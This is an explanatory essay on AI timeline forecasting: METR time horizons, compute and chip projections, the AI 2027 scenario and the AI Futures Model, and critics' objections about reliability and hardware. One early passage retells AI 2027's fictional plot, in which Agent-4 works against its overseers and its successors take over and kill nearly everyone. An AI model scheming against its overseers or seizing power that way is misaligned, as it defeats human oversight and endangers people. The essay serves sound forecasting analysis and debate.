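# Do AI timeline forecasts overstate current capabilities and ignore hardware limits?

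## What AI timeline forecasts are and what the two complaints say

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Some forecasters ask when AI will be able to take over the programming at a leading AI company. Others ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that people use loosely. The AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit whose forecasts have drawn much of the recent argument, defines AGI as AI that can match or outperform the top human experts in nearly every cognitive task. Two people who agree about the technology can still give dates years apart because they have different milestones in mind.

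Careful forecasters spread probability over a range of outcomes instead of giving a single date. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI-testing nonprofit METR, forecast how long a software task the best AI would complete about half the time by the end of the year, measured in hours of skilled human work. Cotra (2026) recalled in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. A timeline forecast instead fixes the ability and gives probabilities for when AI will reach it.

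### AI 2027, its story and its year

A scenario is a dated story of one way events could go. Readers can later check its details against what happened, but each added detail makes the whole story less probable. For example, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the best-known recent scenario, discussed the particular goals that the AIs in his story end up with in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He thought those goals were perhaps 10% or 20% likely, because an AI's exact goals are so hard to predict.

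Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published that scenario, *AI 2027*, on 3 April. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who had written a similar story in 2021. Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean had worked on AI policy, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it readable.

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds the world's largest data centres and focuses its models on speeding up AI research. By early 2026, AI assistants speed up its research on better methods by 50%. Chinese spies steal one of its models in February 2027, and a month later OpenBrain has a superhuman AI programmer. By September it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, and its overseers come to suspect that Agent-4 is working against them. The story has two endings. In one, a committee votes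 to keep using Agent-4, and Agent-4's successors take over the economy and kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company shuts Agent-4 down and builds AIs that it can oversee, and a very small group of people ends up in control of them.

Many readers took the title "AI 2027" to mean that Kokotajlo and colleagues expected AGI in 2027. On 22 November 2025 they added a note to the page saying that 2027 had been their modal year at the time of publication and that their medians were somewhat later. The mode is the single most likely year, while the median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived. The median is later than the mode when the distribution has a long tail of late dates, as it usually does in these forecasts, because AGI cannot arrive before today but could arrive decades from now. For example, a forecaster at the start of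 2026 might put 5% on that year, 18% on 2027, 15% on 2028, 12% on 2029, and spread the other 50% thinly over later years. The mode would be 2027 and the median the end of 2029, and the forecaster would think there was a 77% chance that 2027 would end without AGI.

Part of the tail comes from events that a most-likely story leaves out. In *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, the AI Futures Project imagined that a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each had a 30% chance of happening. Each is too unlikely to include in such a story, but any of them could delay AI, and if they are independent, the chance of at least one is about 66%.

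AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's median for AGI in April 2025 as 2028 and Lifland's as 2031. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested that readers treat the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that he expected events to go more slowly but did not feel safe ruling it out. Newspapers later compared the old mode, 2027, with the authors' newer estimates, which were for later years, and reported the gap as a change of mind. Kokotajlo's median did move from 2028 to the end of 2030 between April 2025 and January 2026, but counting from 2027 adds a year to that shift.

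### Compute, algorithms and time horizons

Most of these forecasts rest on compute, or computing power, which forecasters measure in arithmetic operations or in chips. Training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Because chips differ in performance, forecasters count them in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip. A chip that does the work of two H100s counts as two.

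AI companies spend compute in three ways, and Kokotajlo and colleagues put numbers on each:

- Training compute produces a model. The authors had OpenBrain building data centres in late 2025 that could support a training run of 10²⁸ operations, 500 times GPT-4's.
- Experiment compute goes on testing ideas before anyone commits to a large training run. In the story, 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking 50 times faster than a person, speed up research on methods only about 50-fold, because they have to wait for experiments to run.
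- Inference compute runs the finished model. The authors estimated that OpenBrain could run 200,000 copies of its superhuman programmer, at 30 times human speed, on 6% of its compute.

The three compete. A company that serves more customers has fewer chips left for experiments, unless it buys more.

Algorithmic progress means finding methods that achieve the same ability with less compute. If it halves the compute needed for a GPT-4-level model every year, training one goes from 2 × 10²⁵ operations to 10²⁵ in a year. Kokotajlo and colleagues credited algorithmic progress with about half of recent AI progress and larger amounts of compute with the other half. Effective compute multiplies the two together. For example, a company that uses four times as many operations, with methods that need half as many for the same ability, has raised its effective compute eightfold. The concept is convenient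 but hard to measure, because calculating how much compute a new method saves requires a separate way to judge when two models are equally capable. The AI Futures Project, which builds its forecasts on effective compute, wrote in 2026 that treating training compute as one number that determines ability "seems increasingly fraught".

One such measure of capability is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in programming, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI on the same tasks and fits a curve to the AI's success rate, which falls as tasks take humans longer. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

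That number describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI can work alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The chance of success also isn't 50% on every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check, so two hours is how long a new hire or freelancer would need. Someone who already knows the project would often be quicker.

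METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) reported that the 50% horizon had been doubling about every seven months for six years. METR has since run short of tasks hard enough for the best models and treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. Its latest survey, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in the rest of its title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

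### The two complaints

The first complaint is that forecasts overstate what current AI systems can do, because the systems do well on tidy tests and much worse on real work. *Against the METR graph*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, objects that METR's tasks are contrived and that the group of people it timed was too small and unrepresentative. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained told the *AI 2027* team that an 80% success rate would be shockingly unreliable for anything that has to run without supervision. In November 2026, Hong described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities and hardware, had tried six models on its own staff's work. None met its standard for an employee.

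The second complaint comes from critics who doubt that AI can keep growing at the same rate, because chips, energy and money grow too slowly to sustain it. They may still accept everything that forecasters say about present systems. The AI Futures Project estimates that the computation behind the largest models grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, it would multiply by 1,024 in five more years. Among early critics of *AI 2027*, the analyst Azeem Azhar worried about tariffs on data-centre equipment, and Anton Leicht argued that serving customers would use up the compute that progress needs. Steve Newman argued more broadly that any single stage of AI research that fails to speed up will hold back all the others.

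Someone can make either complaint without the other. A person who thinks current models are superb may still expect a lack of electricity to stall progress. Another may consider the models badly overrated but see no obstacle to yearly improvement.

### Wrong start, wrong slope

The two errors also do different things to a forecast date. Suppose that the time horizon is 1 hour today and doubles every 7 months. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same height on the graph, this growth is a straight line. If S is the starting value, L the level that the forecaster cares about and d the doubling time, the line reaches L after a time

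T = d × log₂(L / S).

A horizon of 128 hours, a little over three weeks of full-time work, is seven doublings away, so at seven months per doubling the forecast is 49 months. If the forecaster started too high and the true horizon is only 15 minutes, the line drops but stays parallel to the old one, and the two extra doublings add 14 months. If the start was right but each doubling really takes 14 months, the line is less steep and the wait doubles to 98 months.

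| Level to reach | Original forecast | True start four times lower | True doubling time twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 hours | 49 months | 63 months | 98 months |
| 1,024 hours (about six months of work) | 70 months | 84 months | 140 months |

The wrong start shifts the arrival date by 14 months in both rows. The wrong slope shifts it by 49 months in the first row and 70 in the second, because its effect grows with the distance to be covered. METR could say that even a tenfold error in its measurements would move arrival dates by only about two years because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, at seven months each. The first complaint can also apply to the finish. Only the ratio of L to S counts, so setting the bar for "can do the job" four times too low produces the same error in months as rating today's models four times too high.

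A large enough error in the starting point can still shift a forecast substantially. In its second-quarter update for 2026, the AI Futures Project offered a simple forecast based on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift was 2 at the time, that the excess over 1 would double every 5 months, and that uplift would be 20 when a leading AI company would rather lose its human engineers than stop using AI for coding. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months. Kokotajlo thought that uplift at the time could be as low as 1.04. Starting there adds 23 months, slightly more than the 21 months added by doubling the doubling time.

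A trend's slope is hard to estimate precisely even when nobody disputes the data. After enlarging its set of tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) found a doubling time of about 196 days using data since 2019, and about 131 days using only data since 2023. Over seven doublings, that difference adds up to about 15 months.

Some objections about hardware concern a one-time loss of computing power rather than a lasting slowdown in its growth. Azhar estimated that tariffs could raise the cost of a leading data centre by 15–17% or more. With training compute growing fourfold a year, about six weeks of growth would make up for that. The AI Futures Project allowed for a delay of a few months. A limit on how many chips the world can make each year, however, could hold down growth for as long as it lasts.

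Real forecasts depart from the straight line in ways that blur the distinction. One of the two timeline models published with *AI 2027* allowed each doubling to take less time than the one before. If the first takes 7 months and each later one takes 10% less, infinitely many doublings fit into 70 months, and the starting value hardly matters. Peter Johnson, a critic of the model, complained that under it even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years. The AI Futures Project conceded that the model's implementation was quick and dirty, but denied that the trend applies from such a low starting point and said it had relied more on its other model.

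In *AI 2027*, AI also speeds up AI research from 2026 onward. Under that assumption, a mistake about what current systems can do also makes the projected slope wrong, because weaker assistants speed up research less. If compute and algorithms each contribute half of the slope, a chip shortage that stops compute growth would still leave the line rising half as steeply, provided researchers can keep finding better algorithms with the experiment compute they already have.

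## How forecasters get from today's systems to a date, and where hardware enters

Forecasters tied AI to computing power long before anyone trained a large language model. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations per second a human brain performs, and predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010. He later moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and future DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg used the same approach, and both predicted the late 2020s. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reviews this history and calls the method's track record surprisingly good, though it is too early to score the late-2020s predictions.

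### Cotra's compute budget

Moravec asked how much compute it takes to run a brain. In a 2020 report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train one, and when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it. TAI, or transformative AI, means AI with at least as big an impact as the Industrial Revolution.

The method needs four estimates. The first is how many operations it would take to train such a model with present methods, using the human brain as a guide. The other three are how fast better algorithms reduce that requirement, how fast the price of computation falls, and how much money a company or government would spend on one training run. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which follows Cotra's report closely, multiplies spending by operations per dollar to get the physical compute available in a year, then adjusts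 for algorithmic progress to get effective compute. In the model, transformative AI becomes possible once effective compute reaches the requirement. Because all four estimates are uncertain, the result is a probability for each year.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the requirement is 10³⁰ operations and that the largest budget today buys 10²⁶. The gap is a factor of 10,000, or about 13.3 doublings. If spending, operations per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each double every two years, effective compute doubles three times in that period and the gap closes in about nine years. If operations per dollar stop increasing, it closes in about 13. The calculation can therefore include limits on both hardware and money.

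Cotra's median was 2050. The researcher Tom Davidson later extended the method to include AI speeding up AI research, and his preferred settings gave 2040. Compute and algorithms then both improved faster than he had expected, so this line of forecasting at first underestimated hardware progress. With newer figures, the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### Chips, power and money in AI 2027

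*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), one of the supporting forecasts published with *AI 2027*, deals only with hardware. It estimated that the world had about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 and would have 100 million at the end of 2027, increasing by a factor of about 2.25 each year. That factor is the product of two annual changes: chips of a given size would become 1.35 times as powerful, and manufacturers would produce 1.65 times as much chip area.

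| Year | World stock of AI chips at year's end (H100-equivalents) | Spending on AI data centres | Power those data centres need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 million | $270 billion | 9 GW |
| 2025 | 18 million | $400 billion | 15 GW |
| 2026 | 40 million | $600 billion | 29 GW |
| 2027 | 100 million | $1 trillion | 62 GW |

Dean reached the figure of 1.65 by examining each stage of manufacture. Silicon wafers looked plentiful, since AI chips had used at most 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the dominant Taiwanese manufacturer, in 2023. Supply was tighter for advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and for the high-bandwidth memory itself. TSMC had announced plans to expand packaging 1.6-fold a year, and the memory maker SK Hynix expected demand to grow at about that rate. Dean thought both companies would beat their plans and double their output each year,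 but he then lowered his estimate because newer chips are harder to make, which brought it very close to the manufacturers' own numbers.

He also expected a wafer shortage after 2027 to cut the growth of chip production from 1.65 to around 1.25 times a year. With the same gains in chip efficiency, the computing power that factories produce would then grow about 1.7 times a year. So the forecasters did consider whether enough chips would exist. But in the story, superintelligence arrives by December 2027, so a limit that starts in 2028 comes just too late to delay it.

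The leading company's compute grows about 3.4-fold a year, faster than the world's, because Dean expected the largest two or three AI developers to go from 5–10% of the world's AI compute each to 15–20%. Over the whole period, its compute grows about 40-fold, which combines a 10-fold increase from new chips with a fourfold increase from its larger share. A company can't keep increasing its share at that rate for long, since another fourfold increase from 20% would give it 80% of the world's AI chips.

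The story relies directly on these figures. For the model Agent-1, Dean started with a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents and assumed that the leading company owns 9% of it and uses 40% of that share for training. That comes to about 650,000 H100-equivalents. Running for seven or eight months at 30% of their theoretical speed, they perform roughly 4 × 10²⁷ operations, or 200 times as many as it took to train GPT-4.

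Unlike packaging and memory, electricity and money don't limit Dean's chip forecast. He derived both from it. He calculated that AI would need about 60 GW worldwide by the end of 2027, with 50 GW of it in the United States, or about 3.5% of the country's generating capacity. The leading company's revenue would rise from $4 billion in 2024 to $140 billion in 2027. The 3.5% share doesn't show whether companies can build and connect 50 GW in time. Dean also wrote that only his estimates of chip production and ownership were relatively independent of the scenario. The revenue and power figures assume that AI improves as fast as it does in the scenario, so they aren't evidence that it will.

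The production estimate has been reasonably accurate so far. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* later put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimated that the stock had tripled in 2025, compared with Dean's estimate that it would roughly double.

### Two routes to a superhuman coder

In a separate document, *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) forecast when a leading company would have a superhuman coder. Nikola Jurkovic was then a Harvard student and part-time intern at METR. To meet their definition, the company must be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

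The first method, time-horizon extension, starts from METR's measurements. In March 2025 the best public model had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need to handle real projects that take people six months. He raised that to ten years on METR's scale, because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and a company's best engineers would beat METR's human times. His 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half.

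Getting from 15 minutes to ten years of work, or 20,000 hours, takes 16.3 doublings. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that each doubling was taking 4.5 months at the time, and at that pace the total is about 73 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is about 37 months. Lifland gave each of these patterns a 45% chance and put the remaining 10% on doublings that get slower. The forecasting model then added about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better AI models in-house than the public can use.

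The model also assumed that AI would speed up AI research along the way, which made its dates much earlier than the doublings alone would. With every setting at its median, it gave September 2028 for steady doublings and January 2027 for accelerating ones. Part of the speed-up came from a bug. In one example that Lifland and Jurkovic later published, AI should have multiplied the pace of research by 1.87 at the halfway point, but their code multiplied it by 3.06. They estimated that the bug had moved their median by about nine months.

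Lifland put more trust in the second method, benchmarks and gaps. It starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR compared models with human experts. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores suggested that AI would match the best humans on these tasks in 2026. Lifland and Jurkovic then listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how many months of progress, at 2024's pace, it would take to close each gap. The forecasting company FutureSearch made its own estimates.

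| Gap to cross after RE-Bench | Lifland's median (months) | FutureSearch's median (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no automatic feedback | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had missed | 5.5 | 14.7 |

Lifland's medians add up to about 42 months and FutureSearch's to about 75. After accounting for the assumed speed-up from AI, Lifland's model had a median of December 2028 and FutureSearch's had a median of 2032. FutureSearch endorsed the method in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* but thought real projects involve more than the list allows for, such as dividing work among a team of agents and combining the results. Most of the disagreement comes from different judgements about individual gaps. Some of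 those judgements rest on very little evidence. Jurkovic, for example, called his number for the feedback gap "mostly an intuitive guess".

These models represent hardware as a schedule of compute growth. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that from 2029 compute would grow at half its previous rate, because companies would struggle to keep raising their investment. At half the rate, a quantity that had quadrupled every year would take two years to quadruple. *Comments on AI 2027* objected that even this slower pace is implausible. But Lifland's medians under both methods fell before 2029, so the slowdown could affect only the later half of his distributions. When he revised the compute schedule in May 2025, one model's median didn't change and the other's moved by two months. The forecasts also assumed no significant disruption to supply chains, so they don't account for a war over Taiwan.

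### Why the takeoff forecast held compute fixed

Forecasters call the period between the first superhuman coder and superintelligence "takeoff", where superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated in *Takeoff Forecast* that, with no growth in training compute, the median length of takeoff would be about a year, with a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive after 2100.

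The forecasters set compute growth aside because they expected software to advance first. A company can use a better algorithm almost at once to train a better AI, which can then look for the next algorithm. They argue that this loop doesn't have to wait for chip factories, which must manufacture a better chip design before anyone can use it in quantity. Scott Alexander described the opposing picture in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, where AIs get a little smarter, automate a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and use the new chips to get a little smarter still, so the whole process takes decades.

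For each stage, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need with a fixed supply of chips, then divided by how much AI would speed up the work. Going from a superhuman coder to an AI that matches the best human researchers would probably take people about four years. If AI makes research 5 times faster at the start of that stage and 25 times faster by the end, it would take about four months.

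The multipliers are meant to account for a fixed supply of chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that superhuman coders would speed up coding about 100-fold but research as a whole only fivefold, because everyone would still be waiting for experiments. To estimate the effect of faster researchers, they asked six AI safety researchers on Slack how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute. The median answer was 60% as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, since work at leading companies depends more on compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. Someone who thinks 30 times as fast with the same chips has a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thought, so the net gain is 30 × 0.22, or about 7. Other factors, such as having many more researchers who are all as good as the best, raised the gain to about 25.

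That is a lot to rest on six people's guesses about a situation none of them had been in. A second survey, of five current or former employees of leading AI companies, did give a similar answer after adjustments. Kokotajlo and Lifland called their surveys informal and better than nothing.

They also replied to critics who think that compute drives nearly all AI progress. They agreed that compute is important, but pointed out that models keep getting better with a fixed amount of it, and that companies pay their top researchers enormous salaries, which would make little sense if talent hardly mattered. Employees they surveyed guessed that a company staffed entirely with its best researchers would progress about six times as fast as one staffed with its median researchers, using the same chips. This suggests that better researchers get more out of each experiment, but it is weaker evidence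 that research could continue at 25 times today's pace without more chips.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the forecasters replaced both timeline methods and the takeoff forecast with a single model. It runs as a loop:

1. The forecaster enters how much compute and how many researchers the leading company will have at each future date. Fixed shares of the compute go to training, to experiments and to running AI coders.
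2. Training compute and software efficiency set the AI's effective compute.
3. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks, and the company's supply of coding labour grows.
4. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the company gets through.
5. Experiments multiplied by "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them, give research effort. Research effort raises software efficiency, and the loop returns to step 2.

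Step 4 is where a shortage of chips holds research back. If K stands for experiment compute and W for coding labour, both after an allowance for diminishing returns, the number of experiments is

X = [a × Kʳ + (1 − a) × Wʳ]^(1/r),

where a is a weight between 0 and 1 and r is about −0.155. Because r is negative, labour can't fully replace compute. If K stays fixed while W grows without limit, the second term shrinks to nothing and X levels off at a^(1/r) × K. With a at one half, for example, a company that starts with K and W both equal to 1 could never get beyond about 87 times its original rate of experiments, however many AI coders it ran. Nobody knows where the real ceiling is. The forecasters' 90% interval for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research ran from 2 to 201 times.

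In step 5, the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to research effort divided by A^β, where A is the efficiency already achieved and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Software progress therefore slows unless research effort keeps growing, whether from more people, more chips or better AI.

The milestone is now the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. To estimate when it will arrive, the forecasters extrapolated METR's time horizon as a function of effective compute, guessed which horizon an Automated Coder would have, and used the trend to find how much effective compute it would need. After that milestone, research taste matters most. If AI's taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even without new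 chips. This happened in 38% of the simulations with Lifland's settings, but with his median settings, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before.

With Lifland's median settings, the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old time-horizon model to December 2031 in the new one. The AI Futures Project attributed about two of the five years to a smaller effect of AI on research before full automation, and about one to updated settings, mostly for time horizons. Another year came from slower projected growth in the leading company's compute and staff. The last came from counting experiment compute as an input to software progress, since the old model had counted only labour. The 2025 forecast therefore considered hardware but gave it too little weight, and correcting that accounted for up to two of the five years.

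METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduced the model to a few parameters and reached a similar answer. Its conclusions were fairly robust, and depended most on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how quickly AI takes over tasks. Its projections for 2035, which include research output 300 to 3,000 times higher, assume that compute keeps growing at current rates.

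### Other ways to set the bar

AI Futures Project's forecasters answered the accusation that they just extend lines on graphs by writing, in *Beyond The Last Horizon*, that "a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start". By August 2026 they were less comfortable with the time-horizon trend. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) named two "huge weaknesses" of time horizons. The first is that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. The second is that people disagree strongly about how much the trend should accelerate as effective compute grows, and their answers lead to vastly different dates. The previous December, Kokotajlo had found that switching from an accelerating trend to a plain exponential delayed his forecast for an Automated Coder by five years, to 2034, with everything else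 unchanged.

He also objected that more skilled people tended to set the human times for longer tasks, and that because of the way METR fits its curve, a model can get better at some tasks and end up with a shorter measured horizon. Longer tasks also cost far more to build and time, so he worried that METR would have to stop measuring just when he most needed to know whether the trend was speeding up.

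The August update therefore added two alternatives, coding uplift and revenue. Kokotajlo's simple uplift forecast puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. Its threshold, a 20-fold speed-up, is easier to think about than a time horizon because it is roughly the point at which human coders no longer add much. The starting value is harder to estimate. METR's study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, the average uplift was 4.

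The growth rate rests on similar surveys. Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI helps them rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. The update corrected for an unusually strong model at the end of that period and put the doubling time at about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months in deference to more cautious colleagues. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. Lifland and colleagues replied that a constant bias would leave the growth rate much the same. That is fair, but the bias could easily grow if employees become more enthusiastic as their company's models improve.

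Extrapolating from revenue is a cruder method. The simplest version, which the forecasters described in December 2025, starts with the roughly $20 billion a year that leading AI companies earn and assumes that their revenue keeps growing 4.1-fold annually. It would then reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The forecasters admitted that every earlier fast-growing technology sector had eventually levelled off and that nobody knows how much revenue would amount to AGI.

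All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Lifland and colleagues found surprising and somewhat encouraging. But this agreement provides little evidence about hardware. The methods estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs in different ways, but the full model uses the same compute projection for all three to estimate when a company will have that much.

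| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance of an Automated Coder by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible. The update also made one change to how hardware enters the forecast. A new algorithm now improves the AI only after the company has trained a model with it, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely.

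### Compute growth as an assumption

The AI Futures Model takes the growth of compute as an input. The AI Futures Project wrote that limits on chip production, investment, hiring or energy may well slow this growth in the near future, so it entered a slower path. But the model does not simulate power stations, memory factories or investors, and disappointing revenue would not reduce a company's simulated chip purchases. By contrast, Cotra's method treated willingness to spend separately, and in Epoch AI's GATE model, investment drives research on AI software. Someone who thinks the AI Futures Model's compute path is too optimistic has to enter another one, and the model provides no way to judge which is more plausible.

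The model omits some things that would speed up progress, including AI that designs better chips, automates their production or speeds up the economy as a whole. Lifland thought these might make a substantial difference within a year, and he considered faster takeoffs more likely than his simulations implied. He also expected companies with vast amounts of AI labour to turn to research that needs fewer experiments. However, he moved his median for timelines later, from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain mistakes and has no separate limit on training data.

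How much a hardware slowdown would matter depends on what drives software progress. In most of the AI Futures Project's simulations, most of the progress toward AGI comes from software. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simpler model in which better algorithms come from experiment compute and AI labour can't substitute for it. The growth rate of time horizons is then proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute grows half as fast, a seven-month doubling time becomes fourteen months. The model rules out a software-only takeoff by assumption, and the paper calls that assumption contestable.

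## The case that forecasts overstate what current systems can do

A forecast that extends METR's time horizon needs a starting value and a growth rate, and critics have attacked both. Some argue that the starting value overstates what today's AI can do, either because it allows too many failures or because METR's tasks differ too much from paid work. The blogger titotal mainly attacked the curve that the *AI 2027* forecasters used to extrapolate from present ability. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, also calls the *AI 2027* scenario fiction that helps AI companies raise money, a complaint about how the forecasters present their evidence.

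### Success half the time

In May 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos reached a 50% time horizon of about 16 hours on METR's graph, alarming many people on social media. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar. The forecaster Peter Wildeford had worried that Mythos had "broken" the graph by solving nearly all of METR's tasks. Marcus pointed out that the same tasks would still be hard enough to test models if METR required 80% or 95% success. He considers unreliability the main problem with generative AI, and progress at 50% success doesn't show that the problem is going away.

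Simple arithmetic shows how much the required success rate matters. Suppose a task is a chain of steps, an AI gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. Its chance of completing n steps is 0.99ⁿ, which is 90% for 10 steps, 61% for 50 and 37% for 100. If a person needs 16 hours for the chain that the AI completes half the time, the AI has the following horizons at different success rates.

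| Required success rate | Longest chain | Time the chain takes a person |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69 steps | 16 hours |
| 80% | 22 steps | about 5 hours |
| 95% | 5 steps | about 70 minutes |
| 99% | 1 step | about 14 minutes |

Halving the error rate doubles every horizon in the table, so they all grow at the same pace. At seven months per doubling, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about 11 months after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon about three and a half years after. If real AIs behaved like this, Marcus's objection would push back a forecast's dates without changing its growth rate. He acknowledges that METR's 80% graph has the same general shape as the 50% one, at a much lower level. But he adds that nobody has data for 95% or 99%, so nobody knows whether those curves will keep rising.

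Real errors are more complicated than the example. An AI that notices its mistakes can recover from them, and Lifland considers this one of the most important skills for long tasks. Failures also cluster on particular tasks. GPT-5 always failed on about a third of the tasks that take people around two hours, so running it again on those would not have helped. A company can keep only the successes if a computer can easily check the results, but even a small failure rate may be too high if nobody checks them.

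The *AI 2027* forecasters Lifland and Jurkovic started from the 80% horizon rather than the 50% one. Lifland required it to reach ten years, far longer than the six-month projects he had in mind. Requiring longer tasks partly makes up for accepting 80% reliability, because if errors compound as in the example, an AI that completed ten-year tasks 80% of the time would complete five-month tasks 99% of the time.

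That defence weakens if the 90% horizon falls further behind the 50% horizon as both grow. In the example, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, forecasts a far wider gap in software engineering (SWE). It predicts that by the end of 2026, AIs will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. So someone can expect very fast progress and still agree with Marcus that the 50% horizon is a poor guide to dependable work.

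Marcus also objects that the graph covers only software. It doesn't show, for example, that Mythos could watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly. He suspects that much of the recent improvement came from tools such as code interpreters and automatic checking, which work best in programming and mathematics.

Lifland told AXRP that the forecasters concentrate on coding because they expect automated coding to lead to automated AI research, which could then quickly produce the abilities AI still lacks. Their forecast can hold even if today's AI isn't general, but it depends on skill at checkable programming carrying over to research, where goals are vague and feedback is slow. Estimates for the gap between the two were far apart, at 6 months from Lifland and 18 from FutureSearch.

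### From benchmark to job

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praised the care METR had put into its tasks. One task is to write a payment-processing program that avoids duplicate transactions across time zones and currencies. The specification is 3,000 words long, and human experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes to complete the task.

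Marcus and Davis objected to measuring tasks by how long they take humans. The time needed to count the words in a passage, for example, depends mostly on the passage's length. METR gave GPT-4 a 50% horizon of 4 minutes, but Marcus and Davis thought that one reasonable collection of word-counting and question-answering tasks could have given a horizon of 30 seconds, and another 20 minutes.

If so, the 4-minute figure describes GPT-4's performance on METR's tasks and very little else. A fixed set of tasks can still show how fast AI is improving, even if the time it gives for each model is not accurate for other work. But the growth rate is misleading if AI improves faster on tasks like METR's than on other work. Marcus and Davis suspected that it does, because companies can generate endless practice problems in software and check the answers automatically.

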